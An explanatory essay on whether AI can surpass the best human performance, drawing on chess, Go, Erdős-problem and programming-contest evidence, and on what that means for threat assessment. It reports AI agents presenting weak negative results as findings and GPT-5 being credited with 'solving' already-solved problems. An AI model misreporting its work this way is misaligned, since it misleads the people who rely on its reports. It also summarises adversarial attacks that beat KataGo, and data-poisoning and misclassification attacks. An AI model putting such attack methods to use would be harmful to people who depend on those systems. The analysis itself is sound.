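# Can AI exceed the best human performance, and what would that mean for threat assessment?

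## What exactly is being claimed?

Threat assessment means judging what harm particular people or groups could and would do, given their abilities, intentions and opportunities, and the defences they face. Assessors have usually been able to assume that the skill behind an attack is human. Artificial intelligence (AI) puts that assumption in doubt because AI systems already do better than any person at some tasks, such as chess and the board game Go. If they can do the same at tasks that matter to an attacker, some attacks that no human could carry out may become possible.

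*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is an influential statement of this argument. It argues that for many tasks, including harmful ones, there appears to be "no principled reason" why the performance observed in humans so far should be the highest achievable, even in fields where the best performance has not changed for a long time. The report had 26 authors, from universities, think tanks, the AI company OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group), and grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. It covers only deliberate misuse, and only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

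The claim about human limits takes up one short paragraph in about a hundred pages. Miles Brundage, the lead author, emphasized it more at the launch. In the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, he said AI systems often go well past human level once they reach it, and asked readers to consider "superhuman hacking, surveillance, persuasion, and physical target identification".

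### Six properties, three changes

The paragraph on human limits belongs to a list of six properties of AI that matter for security:

- AI is dual-use. A program that searches software for flaws helps the people who repair them and also the people who exploit them.
- AI systems are commonly efficient and scalable. "Efficient" means that a trained system completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a human could. "Scalable" means that more computing power, or more copies of the system, lets it complete many more instances of the task. A facial recognition system, once built, can watch many camera feeds for much less than the wages of human analysts.
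- AI systems can exceed human capabilities, in the sense of doing a given task better than any human could.
- AI can increase anonymity and psychological distance. An assassin who sends an autonomous weapon need not be at the scene or look at the victim.
- AI spreads quickly. Powerful hardware may be hard to get, but software and scientific findings are not, and in 2018 other researchers were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks.
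- AI systems have unresolved weaknesses of their own. Attackers can corrupt the data from which a system learns, or craft inputs that it misclassifies.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argues from these properties that threats will change in three ways. First, existing threats expand, because cheap and widely available systems let more actors attack, scalable ones let the same actors attack more often, and targets that were not worth the effort become worth it. Anonymity and distance may also make some people more willing to attack. The paper's main example is spear phishing, fraud by messages tailored to one victim, which takes skilled labour when humans do it. Second, new threats appear, both because AI can do things that no human can and because defenders who deploy AI expose its weaknesses, as when a few altered pixels lead a self-driving car to misread a stop sign. Third,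 the typical character of attacks shifts, and the paper expects them to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

Only part of this depends on AI being better than people. Spear phishing can expand if a machine writes mediocre messages at almost no cost, and Brundage's launch statement also mentioned capabilities that are subhuman but far more scalable than human labour. So an assessor could reject the claim about human limits and still expect AI to lower barriers, letting more actors do harm that experts can already do. Whether AI can raise the harm ceiling, by making possible harm that no expert could do before, does depend on the claim.

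### The three examples

Brundage and colleagues gave voice imitation, drone swarms and malware as examples of attacks beyond human ability. Most people cannot imitate someone else's voice convincingly or build by hand an audio file that passes for recorded speech. Speech synthesis systems were learning to do this, and companies were already selling the technology. The researchers saw no obvious reason why its output could not become indistinguishable from genuine recordings, unless someone designed special authentication measures. Synthetic voices have come much closer to that point since. No team of humans could realistically choose the flight path of every drone in an attacking swarm. Malware inside an air-gapped computer, one with no connection to outside networks, cannot receive commands, so the software has to make any remaining decisions. Autonomous vehicles underwater, or in places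 where an enemy jams radio signals, face a similar restriction.

These examples support the claim unevenly. The voice example compares the machine with most people, not with the best mimics. A gifted impressionist might already fool a listener over the telephone, in which case the novelty lies partly in letting everyone else do it too. In the swarm example, a trained pilot can fly one drone well, and the difficulty is flying thousands at once. In the malware example, a skilled person might do as well as any program, but nobody can be at the keyboard during the attack. The paper's example is Stuxnet, the software that disrupted the Iranian nuclear programme, which shows that people could already manage one attack of this kind by writing the instructions in advance. AI would add something where the software must respond to conditions that its makers did not foresee.

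### Ceilings, headroom and "superhuman"

The human ceiling is the best performance that any person or team has shown on a task. For the hundred-metre sprint, it is the world record. The task ceiling is the best performance that any system could reach with the information and computing power available. Even the cleverest forecaster could not predict next week's rain well from a barometer alone, because its readings do not contain enough information. Headroom is the gap between the human ceiling and the task ceiling. Noughts and crosses has none, because an attentive child can already play it perfectly. Mental multiplication of long numbers has a lot, because a pocket calculator can multiply them much faster than any person.

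"Superhuman" means better than the human ceiling on a stated measure under stated conditions, and the measure can be of four kinds:

| Superhuman in | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Quality | A chess program finds better moves than the world champion. |
| Speed | A satnav replans a long journey in seconds. |
| Scale | A spam filter checks the mail of millions of people at once. |
| Reliability | A supermarket scanner reads the ten-thousandth barcode as accurately as the first. |

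In the 2018 list, "efficient" corresponds roughly to speed (and cost), "scalable" to scale, and "exceed human capabilities" to quality. The list has no separate entry for reliability. The swarm is a slightly odd example of exceeding human capabilities, since it defeats the human pilots through scale rather than quality.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, points out that the human threshold keeps moving because technology and education make people more capable. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligent machine on any task by building one and using it. The report therefore sets a fixed comparison. To count as superintelligent, a system must, among other things, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A threat assessor can use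 a more modest comparison, but still needs to specify who the humans are, what tools they have and how long they get.

A claim of superhuman performance is easy to make when the comparison group is unspecified. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to adjudicate claims about general AI, argues that leaving "humans" undefined in "better than humans" lets the claimant choose a favourable comparison group without admitting it. The 2018 report contains a mild example, noting that the best image recognition systems had reached 98% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, against a "human benchmark" of 95%. That result is real, but the benchmark may not be the best score any human could achieve. For assessing threats, the right comparison is usually the most capable team that a determined group or government could assemble.

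### The argument in steps

With these terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. On many tasks, nobody knows the human ceiling to be the task ceiling.
2. AI systems can pass the human ceiling on some of these tasks.
3. Some attacks are infeasible only because of human limits: nobody can carry them out, or not at a cost worth paying, with human skill, time and labour.
4. Therefore AI could make some of these attacks feasible.

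The conclusion does not quite follow as it stands, because AI might surpass people at one set of tasks while the attacks depend on another. A little notation makes the missing condition visible. For a task on which an attack depends, let *h* be the human ceiling, *c* the task ceiling, *a* the level that an AI system actually reaches, and *r* the level that the attack requires. Human limits block the attack when *h* < *r*. AI removes the block only when *a* is at least *r*, and *a* can never exceed *c*. The full condition is

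*h* < *r* ≤ *a* ≤ *c*.

Headroom (*h* < *c*) is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A system may be far better than the best human and still fall short of what the attack requires (*r*), and if *r* > *c*, nothing can ever carry out the attack. An attack with several steps also fails if there is any step that neither a human nor a machine can perform.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. To support the premise that nobody knows the best human performance is the best possible, it is enough that no one has proved or measured the limit. To show that better performance is possible, and how much better, someone has to calculate the limit or beat the human record.

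Whether AI can exceed the best human performance has to be tested. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence about misuse into plausibility (can the system do this even once?), performance (how well, how dependably and at what cost, compared with other methods and with humans?) and observed use (do people do it in practice?). A single success is evidence of plausibility, but a claim that AI exceeds the best humans needs performance evidence, with strong experts working under comparable conditions. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because the system might have succeeded with a better prompt, extra tools or another attempt. In 2018 the evidence that AI could beat the best humans was good for games and poor for hacking. The winner of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest between automated hacking programs hosted by the US defence research agency DARPA,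 had fared badly against human security experts.

The premise that only human limits stand in the way of some attacks is probably the least examined of the three, and most of the evidence for it would have nothing to do with AI. An attack may be unprecedented because nobody has the skill, but also because the materials are scarce, the police would notice, or nobody wants the result. To support the premise, an assessor would have to go through the attack step by step, study failed attempts, and show that the limit was expertise or labour. The best evidence for the conclusion would be observed use, but Goldstein and Sastry warn that this evidence is patchy because people hide what they do. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based cyberattack when they wrote.

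### What "no principled reason" establishes

The phrase means that the authors knew of no law or argument that limits performance to the human level. That is a good reason not to assume such a limit, but it doesn't show that a higher level exists on any particular task, that engineers can reach it, or when they might. The paper hedges accordingly, referring to "many" tasks, using the word "appears", and expecting some domains to move much faster than others. It also cautions readers not to count on large near-term progress on any given task, and notes that researchers often choose tasks because they are tractable, which makes the famous successes a biased sample.

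Some evidence supported the claim. AI systems had repeatedly reached human level and then surpassed the best humans, with chess the usual example. Nearly all the AI researchers in one survey expected this to happen eventually on every task surveyed, and most thought it more likely than not within fifty years. This evidence has some value, but it can't settle what will happen on a task that nobody has yet tried to automate.

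Even a mathematical proof that a better system exists would not show that anyone can build it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make this point about the universal approximation theorems, which establish that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain. The theorems give no assurance that training on a finite amount of data will find that network. The claim that there is "no principled reason" is weaker than an existence theorem, so it gives even less assurance that a better system can be built.

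Landgrebe and Smith go further and argue that a principled barrier does exist. They describe human intelligence and the open-ended environments in which it operates as complex systems whose behaviour keeps departing from its own past. They conclude that past data are never an adequate sample of what comes next, so nobody can build an adequate model of these systems, and artificial general intelligence is impossible. Even if they are right, the 2018 claim could still hold, because it concerns single tasks and they accept that computers can run partial models of complex systems. An environment that machines cannot predict will also often be one that people cannot predict. In that case, the unpredictability lowers the task ceiling for everyone and gives no special reason to place it at the human level. Their objection is strongest for attacks that would require long improvisation in unfamiliar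 social situations.

Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, consider it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence. They cite the advantages of digital systems, which grow with computing power: faster input and processing, larger memories, exact copying, and direct sharing of experience between copies. These advantages are a stronger reason to expect superhuman speed and scale than superhuman quality, and their claim is mainly about collectives of AI systems. They add that a superintelligence would still be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and computational complexity would limit it.

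### From a capability to a threat

If AI does make an attack feasible, it changes one part of a threat assessment, the attacker's capability. A burglar, for example, has the capability if he can pick the lock, the intent if he wants what is inside, and the opportunity if the family is away; the defences are the alarm and the neighbour who watches the street. In its risk lexicon, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) distinguishes an adversary, who may intend harm without having the capability, from a threat, which has both. UK Government Security asks organisations to list the actors who might harm them and to record each one's motivation, intent and capability, along with a rating. ProtectUK lists capability, intention, available intelligence and timescale as factors in Britain's national terrorism threat level.

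Risk is broader still. *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk assessment from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds that the literature mostly treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. It also finds that the probabilities used are often an analyst's best guess. Guessing is harder for a capability that no expert has had, because there are no past attacks to count. Several of the six properties could also affect parts of risk other than capability. For instance, anonymity and distance may change intent, and scale may multiply opportunities.

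Brundage and colleagues attached a condition to the three changes they described in 2018, "absent the development of adequate defenses". In the notation above, defenders can raise *r*, the level an attack requires, and they can use AI to do it, as they already did in 2018 with spam filters and malware detectors. Brundage and colleagues expected that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from intrusion. They did not claim to know where the balance between attackers and defenders would settle in the long run, and they noted that they still disagreed among themselves on many points.

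## Is the best human performance close to the best possible?

It would be an odd coincidence if the best human performance were also the best possible on many tasks. The human brain did not evolve for chess, algebra or finding flaws in software. It also runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through a birth canal and has only a few decades to learn.

Some limits on human performance are physical. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second. An ordinary processor runs billions of cycles a second, and its signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for about four items. Other limits come from how little time people have to practise. A Go player who finishes ten serious games a day for fifty years will play about 180,000 of them,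 whereas DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. People also get tired and forget things, and when they die, the next generation has to learn the skill from the beginning.

This argument supports headroom in general but can't measure it anywhere in particular. That takes evidence from particular tasks.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways in which an intellect could far exceed ours:

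- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Companies and scientific communities are weak versions of it.
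- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals.

Bostrom expected the collective form to do best on problems that people can split into separate parts, and quality to matter most on the rest. He also thought that any one of the three forms could eventually build the other two. His scheme has no separate form for reliability.

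Faster hardware does not by itself mean better results. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. A faster mind also has to wait for physical processes that thinking speed doesn't change, such as the time a gardener's tomatoes take to grow.

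Even where speed improves quality, the improvement may be small. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examines every line must search about 35^*d* positions to look *d* moves ahead (counting each side's move separately). A computer *k* times faster can search log *k* / log 35 moves further, so a thousandfold increase in speed adds 1.9 moves. Pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice, can reduce the 35 to about 6 at best, and the same increase then adds nearly 4 moves. The comparison between neurons and processors is therefore weak evidence that machines can be better than people in quality. Results are better evidence, and chess has the longest record of them.

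### Chess

Chess players measure strength with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If an opponent's rating is *D* points higher than a player's, the player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

For two equal players, *D* is 0 and *E* is ½. If the opponent is 400 points stronger, *E* is 1/11, or about 9%. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the hobbyists who run tournaments between chess programs ("engines") rate the best ones somewhat above 3,600. If the gap is 750 points, *D*/400 is 1.875, 10^1.875 is about 75, and the weaker side's expected score is 1/76, or about 1.3%. Over a hundred games, that might be two or three draws and no wins.

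This calculation shows how the formula works, but nobody has measured the gap that way. A rating has meaning only relative to other players in the same pool, and humans and engines play in separate pools. If the hobbyists added 300 points to every engine's rating, their predictions for games between engines would stay the same, but the apparent gap to Carlsen would grow by 300 points.

Games between engines and people are more direct evidence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, and Deep Fritz beat Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2 in 2006. After that, the result of an even match was rarely in doubt, so organisers began to give the human a head start. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, received extra material or free opening moves in all four games against the engine Komodo. He drew three and lost one.

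These matches show that it is possible to play better than the best humans, but not how far either side is from perfect play. Endgame tablebases show this for positions with few pieces. A tablebase gives the result of perfect play in every position with up to a certain number of pieces, which is seven, including the kings, in the largest complete tablebases. A program builds it by starting from every checkmate position and working backwards. It marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every legal move gives the opponent a win. When it can mark no more positions, the rest are draws. The seven-piece tables cover more than 400 trillion positions.

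Masters sometimes play far less well than these tables. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne, several times US champion, bet that he could win with king and queen against king and rook, with the computer scientist Ken Thompson's machine defending. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves. Browne failed to win within the fifty moves that the rules allow, studied the ending, and won his second attempt on the fiftieth move. Theorists had believed since the nineteenth century that a player with a knight could reach a safe drawing position against two bishops. Thompson's tables showed in the 1980s that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves.

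These endings are difficult, and people retell them partly because humans got them wrong. Masters play many simpler endings perfectly. The headroom also depends on the measure. Most experts believe chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, a draw is the best possible result against a perfect opponent, and a top grandmaster might occasionally manage one. The headroom is much larger if the measure is how often a player beats fallible opponents. Draughts may have very little headroom on either measure. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that draughts is a draw with perfect play, and the long-time champion Marion Tinsley had lost fewer than ten serious games in over forty years.

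### Go

Go offers a different kind of evidence, because people seem to have improved after a machine beat them. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one in 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move the program preferred, and counted a smaller difference as a better decision.

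According to Kowatek's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, a blog account of the study, the quality of human decisions stayed fairly constant for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Moves that had not appeared in earlier games became much more common at the same time.

The 66 years of flat performance in Go matter most for threat assessment. Professional players were not near the limit in 2015, though an observer could reasonably have concluded that they were, since they train from childhood, compete for large prizes and inherit centuries of theory. Brundage and colleagues had argued that a long-stable record does not prove that performance has reached a ceiling, and Go is probably the clearest example supporting their argument.

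Shin and colleagues compared different periods, so something other than AI may have contributed to the improvement, and they write only that superhuman AI "may have improved" human decisions. They also used a Go program to measure the quality of play, so a player who memorises the openings that programs prefer will score better without necessarily understanding more. City University of Hong Kong's *Unleashing Human Potential*, an account of the research, includes a separate analysis of novelty in moves that differ from the AI's choice, which partly addresses this second problem. But even if all the improvement came from copying, the copied moves would still be better than those professionals had played for decades.

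### Mathematics

Games have fixed rules and clear scores, so they may mislead us about other tasks. Research mathematics is closer to the work an expert team does, and the evidence there changed a lot during 2026. But mathematicians don't compete head to head, so it is harder to decide which humans to compare AI with.

FrontierMath is a math benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Research mathematicians wrote its hardest set of questions, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the tier, and disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and that it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

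Nobody has given Tier 4 to a group of human experts under the same conditions. The nearest comparison is a 2025 contest in which Epoch gave problems from the lower tiers to about forty mathematicians and other strong contestants, who worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. o4-mini, a small OpenAI model of the time, solved 22%. A near-perfect score on Tier 4 is superhuman in breadth, since no single mathematician could answer all the questions. But every problem was written by someone who knows the answer, so no score on a test of this kind can show that a system has gone beyond what people have already worked out.

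Open problems can show whether AI exceeds the best human performance. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems and the other four models solved none.

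Epoch's researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra larger budgets, different set-ups and repeated attempts. It solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

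The other 63 problems remained unsolved after 172 attempts in all. The attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the official run. They produced three more solutions, so more computing helped, but the number of solutions did not rise in proportion to the spending.

The model is being compared with every mathematician who had tried these problems, some of them over decades and without any fixed budget. Bloom chose only problems that people had not solved, so neither the model's 3% score nor its 66 failures shows whether it is better than people. Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary research. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages and a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the problems had been solved by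 29 October, with or without AI.

Many of those solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, covering 372 groups of related results. A model that OpenAI had not made public produced them all. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven of them relevant and found only one with a formal verification.

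Infobae's later article *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (November 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The release is therefore best treated as a large set of partly checked claims, many of which will probably survive further checking.

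The model's success rate is also hard to estimate. OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%) doesn't give a success rate, because OpenAI chose what to publish and some manuscripts contain only partial solutions. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model.

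Some of the human records may have been weak. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed certain questions itself, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. If nobody had worked on a question for long, solving it first is weak evidence of exceeding what humans can do. Someone may also have already solved an "open" problem. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Bloom's website had listed the problems as "open" only because Bloom did not know of a solution.

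Neither doubt applies to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down. The problem had been open for about 90 years and carried a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the motion can break down, along with a version in Lean. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the work took 88 hours with about 10,000 AI agents running at once, plus 17 hours for the Lean version. It is therefore an example of Bostrom's collective form at least as much as of his quality form.

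The comparison with people still has problems. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge also found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the code does reflect a solution, though not the one in the paper. If he is right, the result is good evidence that the best human performance on this problem was below the best possible, though people might have closed the gap themselves before long.

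On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. If the disproof holds, computer scientists had long misjudged a limit that applies to all machines as well as to people. Another result concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, and the company linked it to another of the million-dollar problems. Even if that proof is valid, it may fall short of what the announcement implied. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence that the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes.

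### Programming contests

Programming contests, unlike research mathematics, let human experts and AI systems be compared on the same problems under the same time limit. In the final of a 2025 contest run by the Japanese company AtCoder, twelve invited programmers and an OpenAI system spent ten hours on an optimisation problem with no known best answer. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won and the AI came second. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) mentions this close loss alongside OpenAI's better-known result, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad under the contestants' time limits. The Olympiad contestants were school pupils, and a few of them scored higher than the AI.

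Two months later OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems of the International Collegiate Programming Contest world finals within the five hours allowed. The best human team solved eleven. This is a fairly clear example of AI exceeding the best human performance, but the margin was only one problem, and each team was three students sharing one computer, so the best professionals were absent. A maximum score also doesn't show how much further performance could improve. AtCoder's kind of problem is more informative, because there is always room for a better answer.

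### Superhuman on average

The evidence that most complicates a simple reading of "superhuman" comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program, and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. Ordinary amateurs can beat these programs. They defeat KataGo by steering it into positions that it badly misjudges, typically ones in which its stones form a ring and it fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured.

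The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided. KataGo still had the weakness after its developers trained it against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three kinds of defence, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

These results are consistent with KataGo playing better than any human in normal games, but they violate the Elo formula's assumption that all players can be ranked on a single scale. KataGo beats champions, champions beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. No set of four ratings can predict all four results. A rating averages over the opponents a player happens to meet, so a high rating is little evidence that the player can withstand an opponent who searches for its weaknesses.

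AI-run research provides a more ordinary example of failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model. For each one, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional computing for experiments and web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

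The agents did all the engineering themselves, reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, but they failed on judgement. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them within about ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. One of the authors called an inference "a huge leap". The agents also had AI reviewers to consult, and their own review process never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but they added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A shortage of computing or time can hardly explain the failure, which makes this a milder form of the dog-mind objection.

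The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways, but both companies have released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues also note that agents had already beaten expert human performance on AI research tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model more efficiently. AI ability varies even between similar kinds of work, so performance on one is weak evidence of performance on another.

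Much depends on whether there is a verifier, meaning an easy and reliable way to check whether an attempt succeeded. GPT-6 Astra failed at Erdős problem 548 in two attempts out of three, but Lean rejected the failures, so they cost money but misled nobody. Errors are a much bigger problem without a verifier, because someone has to read every attempt to find the ones that succeeded. First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems from early 2026, is an example. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the mathematicians who set the problems found that public AI systems confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review.

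A system with a superhuman score can still make blunders that a competent amateur would avoid. How much this matters depends on who is using the system. An attacker who can try many times and see immediately which attempt worked may need only one success. An attacker who gets a single chance needs reliability that none of these records demonstrates. So does a defender whose opponents search for positions the system misjudges, as the programs that beat KataGo did.

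## How can a system that learns from people surpass them?

A language model learns mainly by imitation, training to predict each next word in text that people wrote. A model that did this perfectly would write as people do, mistakes included, so it isn't obvious how it could surpass them.

A system that purely imitates people can't surpass the best of them. Suppose several experts answer the same questions, and a model learns to give each answer as often as the experts do on average. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that the model's expected score cannot exceed the best expert's. Its answers are equivalent to picking an expert at random for each question and copying the answer, so its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best one.

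To surpass the people it learns from, a system must do more than copy them. It can average out their errors, learn from search and self-play, learn from a verifier, or apply more computation and wider knowledge to each problem.

### Averaging out errors

Imagine 101 judges who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

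Σ C(101, *i*) × 0.6^*i* × 0.4^(101−*i*), summed from *i* = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.98.

The majority is right 98% of the time, though no judge does better than 60%. This depends on the judges making different mistakes. If they all learned from the same faulty textbook and erred on the same questions, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. Partly shared mistakes give a result in between. Suppose a shared misconception makes all the judges wrong on a fifth of the questions, and each is independently right 75% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.75), but the majority is right on only about 80% of the questions, and adding more judges cannot raise that figure.

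Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a chess model, ChessFormer. They trained three versions on games from the website Lichess, each limited to games by players up to a certain rating. The model received the games as strings of text, without a board or rules, and learned to predict the next character. Each version then played 300 games against weak settings of the chess engine Stockfish.

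| Highest rating in the training games | Rating the model reached |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No clear gain over 1500 |

The first two versions beat their teachers only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model varies its choices. If the model gives move *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, then at temperature *τ* it plays that move with probability

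*p*ᵢ^(1/*τ*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*τ*).

At *τ* = 1, the model simply imitates the players it learned from. If three moves have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, lowering *τ* to 0.1 raises the first to about 79%. At 0.001, the value the researchers used, the model plays that move practically every time. Since a move's probability roughly reflects how many players would choose it, always playing the most likely move amounts to holding a vote among those players.

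A vote helps in chess because weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. The model also played Stockfish's first choice in 30% of positions instead of 23%.

An answer can win a vote without a majority. For *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues invented many facts about fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about them. When each of 100 experts was right about 20% of the facts, a small language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions about those facts correctly. About 20 experts gave the true answer to each question, while the other 80 gave many different false ones.

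ChessFormer 1500 is the more important case for the human ceiling, because it learned from stronger players than the other models did and did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. The stronger players did vary less in their moves. The researchers could measure this only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

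If this explanation is right, averaging should help least at the top of a field, where experts share the same training and blind spots. The Go professionals whose play stayed at about the same level for 66 years are a likely example, since a vote among them could not have chosen a move that none of them considered. A rating of 1500 is also ordinary for an amateur on Lichess, and Zhang and colleagues say their results are no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert. Averaging works well for making a system more reliable than any one expert, but probably not for finding something new.

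### Search and self-play

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, began by imitating strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, left out the imitation and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. It repeats a loop:

1. A neural network takes a position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
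2. A search program follows the most promising moves several turns ahead and revises the probabilities. A queen sacrifice may look terrible at first, for example, until the search finds the checkmate behind it.
3. The program plays whole games against itself, choosing its moves by this search.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess comes closer to the result of the search, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to what happened.
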